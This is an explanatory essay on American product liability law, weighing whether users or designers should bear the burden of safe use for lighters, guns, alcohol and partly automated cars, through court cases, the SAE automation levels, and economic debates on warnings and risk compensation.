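# Should designers or users bear the burden of safe use? Firearms, alcohol and automated driving compared

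## The question and the law it rests on

Some products are safe only if the person using them is careful, and many people predictably are not. When a careless user hurts someone, liability may fall on the user, the company that designed the product, or both in some proportion. Guns, alcohol and partly automated cars all raise this problem.

A three-year-old finds a parent's loaded pistol in a drawer and fires it at a brother. The parent should have locked the gun away, and the manufacturer could have built one that a three-year-old isn't strong enough to fire.

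A bar keeps serving a plainly drunk customer, who runs over a cyclist while driving home. The customer decided to drink and then to drive, but by the last few rounds the bartender was the only sober person in a position to stop him.

A driver turns on a system that steers, brakes and accelerates, looks down at a phone, and hits a stopped truck. The carmaker had told the driver to watch the road at all times, but it had good reason to expect that some drivers wouldn't.

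The question in all of these cases is who should bear the burden of safe use, meaning the duty to prevent harm when people use a product carelessly or wrongly, plus the cost when prevention fails. The burden could fall on the user or on the designer, meaning the company that designs and sells the product (also called the "maker"). A bar designs nothing, but its role is similar to the designer's because it profits from the sale and its staff can see the misuse coming.

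People who argue about who should bear the burden of safe use are often arguing about different questions. Who should take precautions depends on who can prevent the harm most reliably and at the least cost. Who should pay comes up only after prevention has failed, and it can make sense for someone who did nothing wrong, such as an insurer, to pay. Who deserves blame is a moral judgment about how people behaved. These questions can have different answers in the same accident. A parent who leaves a loaded pistol in a drawer deserves blame, even though changing a few pistol designs may be easier than changing the habits of millions of parents, and the maker may be the better one to pay because it can spread the cost over every pistol it sells. Courts mostly decide who pays, and how much their decision depends on fault varies with the legal theory.

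The gun and alcohol law discussed here is mainly American. The United States has far more guns in private hands than any other rich country, and Congress barred the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating them, so disputes about gun design end up with state legislatures and juries. Most other rich countries restrict who may own a gun, which leaves their courts little to decide. Suits against bars exist elsewhere, notably in Canada, but most of the cases and statutes are American. Injured Americans also have more reason to sue, because they are more likely to have medical bills that a public health system would pay in other countries.

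American product law is state law, so there are some fifty versions of it. The nearest thing to a common text is a Restatement, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute publishes. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and courts can adopt or ignore its summaries. The two that matter here are section 402A of the Second Restatement, from 1965, and the product volume of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, from 1998, which the Institute wrote to replace section 402A.

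### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. To win a negligence claim, an injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the injury by breaking it. Many courts once held that a manufacturer owed this duty only to those who had bought directly from it. The New York Court of Appeals abandoned that limit in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*. A wooden wheel had crumbled on a car that Donald MacPherson bought from a dealer. Buick argued that it owed care only to the dealer, but Judge Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car.

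Under strict product liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the seller was careless. Section 402A makes a seller liable for harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" even if the seller took all possible care. Most states have adopted that section, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a law-school casebook chapter. The plaintiff must still show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm.

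The Third Restatement divides defects into three kinds, and a lighter can have any of them. If one lighter in a hundred thousand leaves the factory with a cracked valve and leaks, it has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its plan. If every lighter matches the plan but the plan leaves out a catch that would stop a small child from lighting it, the claim is for a design defect. If the lighter can flare up in a way no buyer would guess and the package doesn't mention it, the defect is in the warning.

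Courts are stricter about manufacturing defects, such as a cracked valve, than about design defects, such as a missing safety catch. Steenson (1998) explains why in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*. A court can judge a manufacturing defect against the maker's own design, and a maker that chooses its level of quality control knows that a predictable number of defective units will get through. In a design case the plaintiff is challenging the design itself, so the court needs an outside standard, which almost always involves asking whether the maker's choice was reasonable. Design liability is therefore strict mostly in name. Nearly all disputes over guns and self-steering cars concern design or warnings.

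### Two tests for a bad design

On March 31, 1998, three-year-old Jenna Calles started a fire in her family's home in Illinois with an Aim N Flame, a utility lighter with a trigger and an on/off switch but no child-resistant device. Her twin sister Jillian died three weeks later. Their mother, Susan Calles, sued the designer, Tokai, and its distributor, Scripto-Tokai. *Calles v. Scripto-Tokai Corp* (2007) is useful because the Illinois Supreme Court evaluated the same lighter under both of the tests that American courts use for product design.

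The consumer-expectations test is the older one. A design fails it if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer, with ordinary knowledge, would expect. Calles wanted the judges to take a child's point of view, but they held that the ordinary consumer of a lighter is an adult. An adult expects a lighter to make a flame and knows that a child who gets hold of one may start a fire. The lighter was no more dangerous than that, so it passed. The test is therefore weak protection for people hurt by familiar hazards, because a maker is safer from suit when the danger is more obvious.

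Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a feasible safer design would have prevented more harm than it cost in money and usefulness. Courts often work from a list that John Wade, a law professor at Vanderbilt, drew up in 1973:

- how useful the product is
- how likely it is to injure, and how badly
- whether a safer substitute exists
- whether the maker could remove the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive
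- whether users can avoid the danger by taking care
- whether users know about the danger
- whether the maker can spread the loss through its prices or insurance

Only the second factor clearly favored Calles. The lighter's usefulness and her own knowledge of the danger favored Scripto, and the judges found the rest neutral or too disputed to count.

The cost of a catch was disputed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had estimated it at 40 cents a lighter, while a 1996 Scripto memo that had come up in another lawsuit apparently put it at 3 cents. On a million lighters that is $400,000 or $30,000. American agencies were already valuing the prevention of one death at several million dollars, so on either figure a catch that saved one life per million lighters would have been worth fitting if money were the only consideration. Scripto's answer was that the Commission had required child-resistant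 cigarette lighters from 1994 but exempted utility lighters until 1999, because it feared that a catch needing a reset after each failed try would let gas build up and then flash. The Illinois Supreme Court left the weighing to a jury. The case ended in a settlement, which the plaintiffs' lawyers, Corboy & Demetrio, announced in *$3.5 Million Settlement for Family of Girl Killed in Fire*.

Scripto had also argued that a simple product with an obvious danger should be exempt from the risk-utility test. The judges refused, reasoning that an exemption would let a maker skip a cheap fix just because everyone could see the hazard. Obviousness still counts in the maker's favor, as one factor among several. I expect any defender of the gun industry would regret that holding more than any other in the case.

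*The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped the consumer-expectations test or limited it in favor of the risk-utility test. Defenders of the consumer-expectations test see it as the most faithful to product law's aim of protecting consumers, while critics call it vague and easy for juries to misuse. It works poorly for new technology because buyers may not know how safe the product could be.

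Under the risk-utility test, juries in most suits judge one feature rather than the whole product. New Jersey Courts, in notes to their model jury charge, quote the law professor David Owen, who says the issue is whether leaving out the feature the plaintiff proposes was "on balance, right or wrong." A plaintiff who argues that a product should not exist at all has a much harder case. The Third Restatement requires a reasonable alternative design, though its drafters said courts might make an exception for something as dangerous and useless as an exploding cigar. Steenson notes that Minnesota does not require an alternative in every case. Alcohol is the clearest example of a product with no safer version that would still be the same product, and the Texas Legislature lists it with sugar, tobacco and butter among the common products whose dangers consumers already know. This helps explain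 why drunk-driving suits target bars rather than distillers.

### When the user is careless

A maker cannot assume that people will use its product properly. The Third Restatement's definition of a design defect covers "foreseeable risks," and its comments extend this to foreseeable misuse, which is use that goes against instructions but that the maker could reasonably have predicted. A child playing with a lighter is a clear example, but other cases are harder. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, an article in In Compliance Magazine, cites a list from Owen's treatise in which courts found it foreseeable that a baby would drink furniture polish from a bright red container, but unforeseeable that someone would throw a beer bottle at a utility pole. Courts have disagreed about whether it is foreseeable that teenagers will rock a vending machine until it falls on them.

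Makers usually reply that they warned people. Under comment j to section 402A that was nearly a complete defense, because a seller could assume that users would read and heed a warning. The Third Restatement rejects this in comment l, since users "may be likely to be inattentive," and says a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. A maker must design out a danger if it reasonably can, and otherwise an adequate warning is normally enough.

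The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) is a hard test of that rule. Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded. A red and yellow label on the tire warned never to do this and showed a worker flying through the air. Martinez thought the rim was 16 inches because he had just taken a 16-inch tire off it. Competitors had used a stronger wire in the tire's edge since the early 1980s, and Goodrich adopted it a year after making this tire. The majority upheld the jury's verdict against Goodrich. The dissenters thought the warning made the tire reasonably safe as a matter of law, and pointed out that few such accidents had involved tires with this label. That is a fair point about how well the label worked, but the majority treated it as evidence for a jury to weigh.

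A year later a federal appeals court applying Maryland law reached the opposite result in *Hood v. Ryobi America Corp.*, which also appears in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*. Wilson Hood had unscrewed the blade guards from his new saw despite at least seven warnings, and about twenty minutes later the blade flew off and took part of his thumb. The judges acknowledged that "we are all afflicted with lapses of attention" and that a warning should not excuse a maker from guarding against such lapses. But they said that Hood's act was not a lapse and that his own conduct had caused the injury.

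The two decisions differ partly because Maryland still followed comment j and Texas did not. The facts also differ, since Martinez made a mistake while Hood deliberately removed four screws. But the distinction between a lapse and a deliberate act doesn't hold everywhere. Owen's list of foreseeable misuses includes disabling a machine's safety devices.

*Hood* also illustrates superseding cause, a later act so independent of the maker's choices that a court treats it as the real cause of the harm and does not hold the maker liable. If an arsonist uses a lighter to burn down a warehouse, the arson would normally be a superseding cause, so the maker would not be liable for the missing catch. A three-year-old's play would not be one, because a catch is meant to prevent exactly that. The hard cases involve deliberate wrongdoing that the maker could easily have predicted.

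### Dividing the loss

An injured person who was at all careless recovers nothing under contributory negligence, an old rule that a handful of states keep. Most states have moved to comparative fault, in which a jury assigns each party that caused an injury a percentage of the responsibility. Suppose a jury values a burned child's injuries at $1 million and finds the lighter's maker 60 percent responsible and a parent who left it on the counter 40 percent. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the maker owes the child $600,000. In a state that keeps joint liability, the child can collect the whole million from the maker, which may then try to recover $400,000 from the parent. The percentages can surprise people. In *Martinez*, the jury put 100 percent on Goodrich, though Martinez had ignored every warning on the label.

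A user's carelessness can therefore count against them twice. In the risk-utility test, a danger that users could easily avoid weighs against finding a defect. The jury then considers the user's carelessness again when it assigns percentages of fault.

The million dollars in that example is compensatory damages, meant to make up for the plaintiff's medical bills, lost earnings and pain. Punitive damages are an additional award meant to punish and deter, and a plaintiff has to prove something much worse than ordinary carelessness to get them, such as gross negligence or a conscious disregard for safety. The jury in *Martinez* awarded $5.5 million in compensatory damages and $11.5 million in punitive damages. Goodrich had faced thirty-four other lawsuits over mismatched tires, but the court of appeals found no evidence of gross negligence and struck out the punitive award, so a maker can know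 about accidents and still owe only compensation.

### Levels of driving automation

For cars, what counts as careless use depends on what the system leaves to the human. The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards. It defines six levels, of which SAE groups Levels 0 to 2 as "driver support" and Levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving." According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), SAE simplified its public chart over the years to show clearly who is in charge of safety.

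| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in briefly, as with emergency braking | The human |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both together | The human |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | The human, throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions and asks the human to take over when it cannot go on | The system while engaged; the human must respond when it asks |
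| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself | The system |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could drive | The system |

The "set conditions" are the system's operational design domain, the roads and conditions its makers designed it for, such as divided highways in dry weather. The driver in the opening example was using a phone at Level 2, or partial automation. At this level the car steers and brakes, often for long stretches without a mistake, and the driver's only job is to watch for mistakes. Many makers add driver monitoring, which uses sensors to check whether the driver is paying attention and triggers warnings or a shutdown if not. SAE's levels are an engineering classification and do not determine who pays after a crash. A driver who looks away at Level 2 is misusing the system, but a court still has to decide whether the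 carmaker should have foreseen the misuse and designed for it.

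## The case for leaving the burden on the user

Many people think a driver who looks down at a phone and hits a stopped truck should pay for the crash if the carmaker had told drivers to watch the road. They would leave the burden of safe use on the user unless the product failed or hid a danger. A maker would still pay for injuries caused by a lighter with a cracked valve, but not for injuries caused by a buyer ignoring a danger any adult knows about.

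Five arguments support this position, and someone can reject one of them and keep the rest.

### Choice and control

1. People should answer for harm that comes from an act they chose, knew to be dangerous and could have stopped.
2. The person holding the gun, the glass or the wheel makes that choice. The maker sold the product months or years earlier and can't step in.
3. So the user should answer for the harm.

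The libertarian law professor Richard Epstein (1977), in *Products Liability: The Gathering Storm*, puts self-inflicted harm in the same class as harm from earthquakes and floods. The victim may well need compensation, he writes, but that doesn't show that anyone else committed a wrong. Courts reasoned similarly when they held that a drunk driver, not the bar, was the sole cause of a crash. Tesla has argued much the same in court about drivers who looked away.

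But many accidents involve no choice of this kind, as when someone forgets a pistol in a drawer. Jillian Calles, who died in the fire her sister started, made no choice either. Showing that the user is to blame for an injury also doesn't clear the maker, because both can be at fault. The argument does hold against users who take a risk on purpose and then sue over their own injuries, like Wilson Hood, who unscrewed the guards from his saw.

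### A product that works

1. A maker undertakes to sell something that does its job when people use it as directed.
2. The gun fired when someone pulled the trigger, and the whiskey was whiskey.
3. The maker kept its side of the bargain, so the harm belongs to the user.

Traffic law has long divided responsibility between designers and drivers. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) uses brakes as an example. Designers and suppliers must build them to a detailed standard, but they need not make sure that the driver presses the pedal. *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless Vehicles* (Wyatt, 2019) describes a California federal case, *Taragan v. Nissan*, in which the judge reasoned similarly. Older cars would not release the key until the driver had shifted into park. Nissan's electronic fob came out whether or not the car was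 in park, and owners complained that they had lost a reminder that kept cars from rolling away. The judge dismissed the claims in 2013, partly because a driver should put the car in park "as a matter of common sense and prudence."

But the maker decides what a product is made to do, and a design suit challenges that decision. The lighter in the Calles house worked as designed. If that were a complete defense, no design could be defective. Governments have also changed how responsibility is divided between makers and users when it suited them. Keeping to the speed limit is the rider's duty, yet McLachlan and colleagues point out that in 1977 Britain added a maximum design speed of 30 miles an hour to its definition of a moped and made manufacturers fit a device to limit mopeds to that speed.

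The case for leaving the burden on the user is still good when a maker can't remove a danger without ruining the product. For example, a kitchen knife sharp enough to cut meat can also cut a finger.

### The rule on obvious dangers

For several decades many American courts turned these two arguments into the "open and obvious danger" rule, under which someone hurt by a hazard they could see had no claim against the maker over the product's design. The best-known statement of the rule came from New York's highest court in *Campo v. Scofield* (1950), after the unguarded rollers of an onion-topping machine caught a farm worker's hands. The judges held that a maker had done enough if the machine worked properly and had no hidden defect or danger unknown to the user.

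The rule gave manufacturers a bad incentive. A company that left the rollers exposed was safe from lawsuits, while one that fitted a flimsy guard, which made the danger harder to see, might not be.

The same court gave up the rule in *Micallef v. Miehle Co.* (1976). Paul Micallef operated a printing press, and a speck of debris on the plate was spoiling the pages. Printers usually removed debris by holding a strip of plastic against the plate while it spun. When Micallef did this, the press pulled in the plastic and his hand. He knew the risk, but stopping the press would have delayed production by hours. An expert testified that a guard would not have interfered with the work.

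The judges thought the old rule too rigid for an industrial society in which people can't always grasp how dangerous a machine is, and they noted that the manufacturer is usually better placed to find and fix the problem. They also saw the rule as a leftover from the days when an injured buyer practically had to prove deceit, which was impossible if the seller had hidden nothing. After *Micallef*, a maker had to take reasonable care even against visible dangers, but a jury could still count the obviousness of the danger against the user. Most states made the same change, and the Illinois judges followed it in *Calles* when they refused to exempt simple lighters.

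### What careful users pay

1. Safety features cost money and get in the way, and makers recover the cost of lawsuits through their prices.
2. Careful users don't need the protection.
3. It is unfair to charge or hinder people because others are careless.
4. So the law should leave buyers free to choose a cheaper or simpler product and live with the risk.

*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) describes, and rejects, the libertarian objection that product liability stops citizens "from trading cost for safety." Suppose a tool causes an average of 25 cents of harm per unit when the buyer is careful and $1.75 when the buyer is careless, and half the buyers are careful. If the maker pays for all the harm and adds the $1 average to the price, each careful buyer pays 75 cents toward other people's accidents.

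Lawsuits also add to what buyers pay. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) imagine a widget that costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm, with legal costs of 40 cents per widget for the maker and another 40 cents for the buyer. The widget then costs the buyer $11.80 in total. Someone who values it at $11.50 goes without, although it is worth more to them than the $11 it costs society to make and use. They argue that damages for pain and suffering also leave buyers worse off, because few people would choose to buy that kind of insurance. If a car carries a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 award, its price rises by $1,000, and by their calculation the buyer ends up $365.84 worse off.

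This is a serious argument, but careful and careless people are not two fixed groups. Roberto Martinez, for example, mistakenly thought he had a 16-inch rim. Child-resistant catches on lighters also protect careful parents from their own lapses and from their neighbors' lighters. Leaving the cost on users doesn't end the subsidy either. Health insurers and public programs cover most of the injured person's hospital bills, so careful people still pay, through premiums and taxes, for accidents with products they may never have bought.

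The objection that safety features hinder users is harder to answer than the objection that they raise prices. A gun owner with arthritis who can't pull a stiff trigger can't fire the gun, and a lower price wouldn't change that. The stiff trigger might save somebody else's toddler, but that doesn't make up for the owner's loss.

### Whether protection makes people careless

1. People take care partly because carelessness hurts them or costs them money.
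2. A safer product, or a maker who pays, makes carelessness less painful.
3. So protected users take less care, and some or all of the benefit disappears.

Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else covers the loss, is probably weak here, since few people would risk a hand for the right to sue, and comparative fault reduces what a careless plaintiff collects. There is more evidence for risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer product by taking more risks.

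In the mid to late 1960s, the federal government required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would be 20 percent higher without such devices. In a famous 1975 study, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, the economist Sam Peltzman objected that those studies ignored how drivers would respond. Drivers want to get places quickly as well as safely, so if crashes become less deadly, some will drive faster or pay less attention.

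Peltzman estimated how factors such as income, speed, drinking and the share of young drivers had affected the death rate before the car safety rules. He then projected what the rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. He found that the offset to the rules' safety benefit was "virtually complete." Fewer people died inside cars, but pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents increased. For that to be right, riskier driving must have raised deaths by about a fifth, which is a lot to attribute to belts and padding.

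Other researchers soon disputed the result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to the fatality rates Peltzman had combined and to some of his proxy measures. When he reworked the model to account separately for cars and motorcycles, he found that regulation had reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, used a richer data set and found little or no offsetting.

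The effect does show up in motor racing. Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars got safer between 1963 and 1973, leaving casualties about the same on average, according to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*. In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist David Henderson cites a 2010 study of NASCAR in which a mandatory head-and-neck restraint nearly eliminated serious driver injuries while accidents per race went up. But racing teams pay drivers to use added safety to go faster, so these results are weak evidence about how commuters behave.

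In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) make a criticism that applies to much of the research supporting Peltzman's opponents. They point out that crash tests leave out the driver's behavior and that police reports cover only people who crashed. A study based on those reports can show that belts save people in crashes but miss any extra crashes that belted drivers cause. In earlier work with Fred Mannering, they found that riskier driving seemed to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes.

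Peltzman has become modest about the numbers. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with his university's business magazine, he calls his 1975 research "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He stands by the theory and says the continuing debate is about how large the response is in particular cases.

Users probably offset some of a safety feature's benefit by taking more risks, especially when they notice the protection, but nobody has good grounds for assuming they always cancel it out. This offset is also an odd reason to leave makers alone. The extra victims in Peltzman's results were pedestrians, and the natural remedy is to make drivers compensate the people they hit, which a court can do whether or not the carmaker also pays.

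### Judging a design after the accident

1. A fair judgment of a design has to weigh every use and every accident, as the maker could have foreseen them.
2. Jurors meet one injured person and hear about one feature that would have spared them.
3. Knowing how things turned out makes the accident look more predictable than it was.
4. So juries will condemn reasonable designs, and the law should give them less to decide.

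Experiments support the claim about hindsight. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. They told another group that the flood had happened, and most judged the city negligent for skipping the same precaution. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, courts have particular difficulty with new products, which may be safer overall than what they replace but carry unfamiliar risks. If juries punish unfamiliar risks more heavily, makers have a reason to keep the old design.

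Hindsight distorts judgments about users too. Goldberg and Zipursky concede that jurors sometimes get the science and the damages wrong and can be "harsh in their judgments about victim behavior." After a crash, a two-second glance at a phone looks reckless. If hindsight is a reason to distrust juries on design, it is also a reason to distrust them on the driver's conduct, so the argument doesn't favor either side by much. It does support specific repairs, such as judging a design by what was feasible when the maker sold it, and some caution with technology as new as automated driving.

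### Is product liability worth its cost?

Polinsky and Shavell, who teach law and economics at Stanford and Harvard, make a broader case against maker liability. They ask what it adds when buyers already avoid products with a bad reputation, agencies set safety standards, and most injured people have some insurance. It might add very little for products that are widely sold and closely watched. Their argument doesn't depend on juries making mistakes or users deserving blame.

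Evidence that manufacturer liability does little for safety comes from three industries. The liability costs of small-aircraft makers rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than before. John Graham's statistical analysis of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no measurable benefit from liability. Suits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine rose from about two a year in the late 1970s to an average of 217 a year in the mid-1980s. The vaccine didn't change, but its price rose twentyfold, and over a million fewer preschool children got it.

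Polinsky and Shavell weigh this against the legal costs. Victims receive about 46 cents of each dollar that defendants pay out, so getting $100 to an injured person costs at least another $100. They compare this to a cash machine that charges a $100 fee for a $100 withdrawal.

Goldberg and Zipursky, law professors at Harvard and Fordham, answer that a handful of weak studies can't justify abandoning a body of law. Planes and vaccines are unusual products. Graham's case studies, which Polinsky and Shavell also use, found that liability often contributed to safety improvements in cars and sometimes sped them up. In a 1983 interview study, executives at large firms said liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, though they found its signals confusing. Buyers also learn of dangers slowly. Defective Firestone tires probably killed several hundred people before the recall.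 Some of what buyers and regulators know about dangerous products comes from lawsuits.

Goldberg and Zipursky mainly argue that an injured person's legal right to hold the manufacturer accountable has value of its own, whatever its effect on accident rates. If a badly designed folding chair cuts off someone's finger, a fine or a fall in sales doesn't make the manufacturer answer to that person.

In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell complained that their critics had misrepresented them, since they had never proposed ending liability for all widely sold products. They also noted that their critics cited no study showing that product liability had reduced accidents and had mostly ignored its costs. Both complaints are fair. But failing to detect an effect in three industries does not show that there is none, and much of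 the disagreement is over which side has to prove its case.

The economic argument has limits that matter for guns and cars. Polinsky and Shavell discuss harm to a company's own customers, and they say the case for liability is stronger when the victim is a stranger, because strangers can't punish the company by shopping elsewhere. A cyclist hit by a drunk driver is a stranger to the bar, and a pedestrian hit by a car is a stranger to the carmaker. The argument also relies on regulation, which is extensive for cars but very thin for gun design.

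### Who holds the view now

Lawyers who defend manufacturers make this case most often. Bexis (2010), on a blog about drug and device litigation, welcomed the Polinsky and Shavell article as proof that courts had no evidence for their repeated claims about liability and safety. Wyatt, a partner at the law firm Skadden, predicted that driver fault would remain an issue in crashes of partly automated cars and that a wholesale shift of liability to manufacturers was unlikely soon, "or perhaps ever."

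Some legislatures have put this burden on users by law. In 2005 Congress shielded gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products, and in 2023 Florida barred people who are more than half to blame for their own injuries from recovering damages in most negligence cases. Insurers supported the Florida change, but their interests are mixed. Those that insure manufacturers gain when users bear the burden, while those that insure drivers want to recover some of their payouts from carmakers.

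Scholars now argue more about cost than blame. Maheshri and Winston warn policymakers against rushing to require automated safety features based on inflated estimates, although they accept that even low levels of automation can reduce crashes.

Carmakers defend user responsibility only in some cases. Wyatt notes that Volvo, Mercedes-Benz and Google had all said they would accept liability for accidents involving their self-driving technology, where the person in the car no longer has driving duties to neglect.

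## The case for putting the burden on the designer

Supporters of designer responsibility would go further than the carmakers that accept liability for self-driving cars. They would also hold a company responsible for carelessness it could have foreseen, if it could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. They can agree that the user did something wrong, but a company that designs for a million buyers knows roughly how many will be careless, and one change to the design can protect them all.

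### Remove, guard, warn

Safety engineers deal with a hazard in a fixed order. They remove it if they can, put a barrier in front of it if they can't, and warn people about whatever danger is left. ISO 12100, the main international standard on machine safety, follows this order. The onion-topping machine in *Campo* had open rollers. Its designer might have fed the onions down a chute to keep workers' hands away from the rollers or, failing that, added a cage to block stray hands. A sign telling workers to keep their hands clear would come last. In Compliance's *The Duty to Warn* treats warnings as a way to handle the "residual risks" that most products have however safe the design.

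Warnings come last because they depend on the user every time. A cage protects a tired worker as well as an alert one, and the maker has to get it right only once. A sign works only if the worker has read it, understood it, remembers it and acts on it. Suppose a careful worker reaches toward the rollers 1,000 times a week and forgets the sign only once. A company with fifty such workers would have about 2,500 lapses a year, though most would be harmless.

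Guards have drawbacks too. Wilson Hood unscrewed his, and regulators feared that a catch on utility lighters would let gas build up. Engineers should expect people to remove a guard that slows their work.

### Why people miss warnings

Howard Latin, a law professor at Rutgers, argued against relying on warnings in *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994). He criticized comment j, the rule that let a seller assume users would read and heed a warning. As Hanson and Kysar (1999) explain in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, Latin thought the rule treated the user as a "Rational Risk Calculator" who studies the label, weighs the danger and makes a choice. He wanted courts to picture a user prone to "Mistake and Momentary Inattention" instead.

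Some users may never take in a warning because they are children, read poorly, or give up on a crowded label. Others read it once and forget it, since hardly anyone rereads a label before each use. In some accidents, the user acts by reflex, with no time to remember the warning.

Experience also leads users to discount warnings, because most uses of a dangerous product end safely and they come to expect the same next time. Buyers often find the warning inside the package after paying, when they would rather not hear that they chose badly. Even people who believe the warning may think it is meant for others, because they blame accidents on poor judgment and rate their own judgment highly.

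A longer label can make things worse. In a field experiment with 957 consumers, Joel Huber of Duke University and his colleagues found that the more people recalled about a product's risks, the less they recalled about how to use it.

The economist Kip Viscusi accepted many of Latin's points about how people handle warnings but called Latin's view extreme, summing it up as "Everything goes wrong." Viscusi thought that people tend to overestimate small risks and that bad warnings should be replaced with better ones. He proposed a national vocabulary for warnings, with legal protection for companies that used it. He liked warnings because they leave people free to take risks they understand.

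Viscusi cited a study of household bleach as evidence that warnings could work. Without a warning, 16 percent of people knew not to mix bleach with toilet bowl cleaner, a mixture that can give off poisonous gas. With the leading brand's warning, 23 percent knew. But Hanson and Kysar point out that more than three quarters of those who got the warning still didn't know this.

Much of the dispute between Latin and Viscusi was over whether people overestimate or underestimate risk, but Latin's point about inattention doesn't depend on the answer. A driver who knows how dangerous it is to look at a phone, or even overestimates the danger, can still look when the phone buzzes.

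### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, made the economic argument in *The Cost of Accidents* (1970). He wanted the law to minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider," the party who could have prevented it with the least money and trouble, so that this party has a reason to act.

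These invented figures illustrate the argument for a printing press like the one that injured Paul Micallef. Over its life, each press causes an average of $1,000 in hand injuries. A guard would prevent them for $300. Printers could also prevent them by stopping the press whenever they clean it, but that would cost $5,000 in lost work. If printers bear the burden, they go on cleaning the press while it runs, because the injuries cost less than stopping. If the maker bears the burden, regardless of who was to blame for the injuries, it fits the guard, and the two sides together are $700 better off.

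A well-informed printer would pay an extra $300 for the guard whatever the law said. Hanson and Kysar quote a reason Calabresi gives to doubt that buyers behave this way: people think accidents happen to "the other guy," and statistics don't persuade them otherwise. The buyer is also often not the victim, as when a printing company chooses a press that injures a worker's hand.

Under this test, the user is sometimes the cheapest avoider, as with cuts from a kitchen knife. The designer is more likely to be the cheapest avoider when the accident comes from a common lapse, because the alternative is to change the habits of everyone who buys the product. Courts may struggle to estimate the cost of a precaution that nobody took, as the dispute over the lighter catch in *Calles* showed.

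### How car crashes became a design question

In the early 1960s, American carmakers and safety campaigns mostly blamed crashes on drivers. The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked that attitude in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). The book is best known for its chapter on the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair, a small rear-engined car, but it also describes the "second collision," in which the people in a crashing car hit its dashboard, steering wheel or windshield.

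According to The Henry Ford's museum catalog entry *1960 Chevrolet Corvair Sedan*, Corvair sales slipped after the book came out, and production ended in 1969. In 1970 Nader wrote to the Secretary of Transportation about the car, and the department's road-safety agency, NHTSA, then ran extensive tests on the 1960 to 1963 models. It found that they had no abnormal tendency to lose control or roll over and handled at least as well as some other cars of the time. Nader may therefore have been wrong about the Corvair's handling, but his point about the second collision didn't depend on how the car handled.

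The lawsuit that established that point in law also involved a Corvair. On February 18, 1964, Erling Larsen was driving a borrowed 1963 model in Michigan when he had a head-on collision. The car's solid steering shaft started less than three inches ahead of the front tires and ended in front of the driver. The impact drove it back into his head. Larsen claimed only that a better design would have reduced his injuries, not that the shaft had caused the crash.

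General Motors answered that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer to crash in. It argued that people buy cars to travel in, and that a collision is not an intended use, even if the maker can foresee it. Another federal appeals court had accepted this reasoning in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), and the trial judge in Larsen's case followed it.

The Eighth Circuit's *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968) reversed that ruling. Judge Floyd Gibson cited estimates that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some time in a crash that injured or killed someone. He reasoned that a company that knows this cannot say it doesn't intend its cars to be in accidents. Because collisions were "statistically inevitable," whether or not the driver was at fault, the maker had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries.

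He limited the maker's liability to the extra harm the design caused. If a jury decided that Larsen's injuries came to $100,000 and would have been $20,000 with a safer steering shaft, General Motors would owe $80,000. The judges settled only the legal question and sent the case back without deciding whether the shaft was defective. In *Polk v. Ford Motor Company*, the same court later called *Larsen* the landmark on second collisions.

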